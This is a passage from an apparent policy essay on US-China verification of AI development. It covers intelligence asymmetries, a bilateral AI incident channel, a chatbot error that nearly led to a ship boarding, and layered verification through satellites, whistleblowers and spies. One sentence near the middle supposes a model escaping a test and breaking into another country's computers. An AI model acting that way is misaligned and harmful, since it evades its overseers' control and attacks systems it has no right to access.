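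A government with better sources can take more comfort when they report nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing and Washington each start with a 10% suspicion that the other has a secret project. Beijing's sources would report a real one 90% of the time, Washington's only 30% of the time, and neither side's sources ever raise a false alarm. If nobody reports anything, Beijing's suspicion falls to about 1% and Washington's only to about 7%. With any similar figures, the worse-informed government stays nervous, which is dangerous for its better-informed rival as well.

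The imbalance is smaller for finished models, because several leading Chinese companies publish their weights and the leading American ones do not. Published weights give little warning of a surprise, though, because it would come from an unreleased model.

Either side may also not have the sources this argument assumes. No court has convicted anyone of spying inside a frontier laboratory on a government's orders, and there is no public evidence of an American source in a Chinese laboratory. Chinese access to American laboratories is more plausible than the reverse, given the American companies' weak security. If only China can see in, Washington has more to gain than Beijing from replacing spying with agreed inspections, and Beijing could reasonably ask for a large concession in return, such as easier access to chips.

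### The incident channel of September 2026

The two governments have begun to set up more open ways to communicate about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

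The statements don't define an incident. In late September the Chinese site Huxiu wrote that the channel was still a concept, with no agreement on who would decide that a threat was serious enough to report. The American trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and they recommend "a habit of talking" in their title. The two governments scheduled their next exchange on AI for November.

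A near-accident that spring shows how such a channel might help. According to Huxiu's account of CNN's reporting, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship's voyage, and the chatbot's output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the analysts' report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. A Chinese spy in an AI laboratory could not have warned Beijing about the mistake, because it happened in a military office. If the boarding had gone ahead, a direct line would have let Washington explain it within minutes.

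The channel would also be the natural place to report that a model had escaped from a test and broken into the other country's computers. Such a report would be fairly believable, since few governments invent embarrassing accidents. A denial that a secret project existed would be much less believable, because a government with a secret project would issue the same denial. The channel can therefore help with accidents, but it cannot provide the reassurance about the race that mutual spying is supposed to provide.

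### Spies as one layer of verification

Some proposals for AI treaties give intelligence a limited role. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need little or no help from the country under suspicion, including satellite images, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspections and reports from the chips would supplement these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

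Nuclear inspectors have used outside intelligence to decide where to seek access. In 1993, American satellite photographs helped persuade the International Atomic Energy Agency to demand access to two suspicious sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs could not establish what was at the sites, but they allowed the inspectors to make a specific request, and North Korea's refusal gave other governments more reason to suspect it was hiding something.

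A protected whistleblower would be the nearest human equivalent of the satellites in the 1972 agreements. Each state would promise not to punish an employee who reported a violation to the inspectors. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, wanted nuclear disarmament treaties to give citizens this right. Such protection would suit AI well, because an engineer can notice a violation that no camera would catch. But it would be difficult to get employees to trust the promise. A researcher in Hangzhou whose employer holds his passport would need more assurance than a treaty clause, and an American with unvested stock might also hesitate to report.

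Spies would remain useful as a check on all this, and each spy would have less to prove. Suppose satellites would catch a hidden project 50% of the time, whistleblowers 30% and spies 30%, all independently. The project would escape all three about 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% if the other side relied on spies alone. If the cheaters used a company's ordinary data centre, where satellites would detect nothing new, only whistleblowers and spies could catch them, and they would escape 49% of the time.
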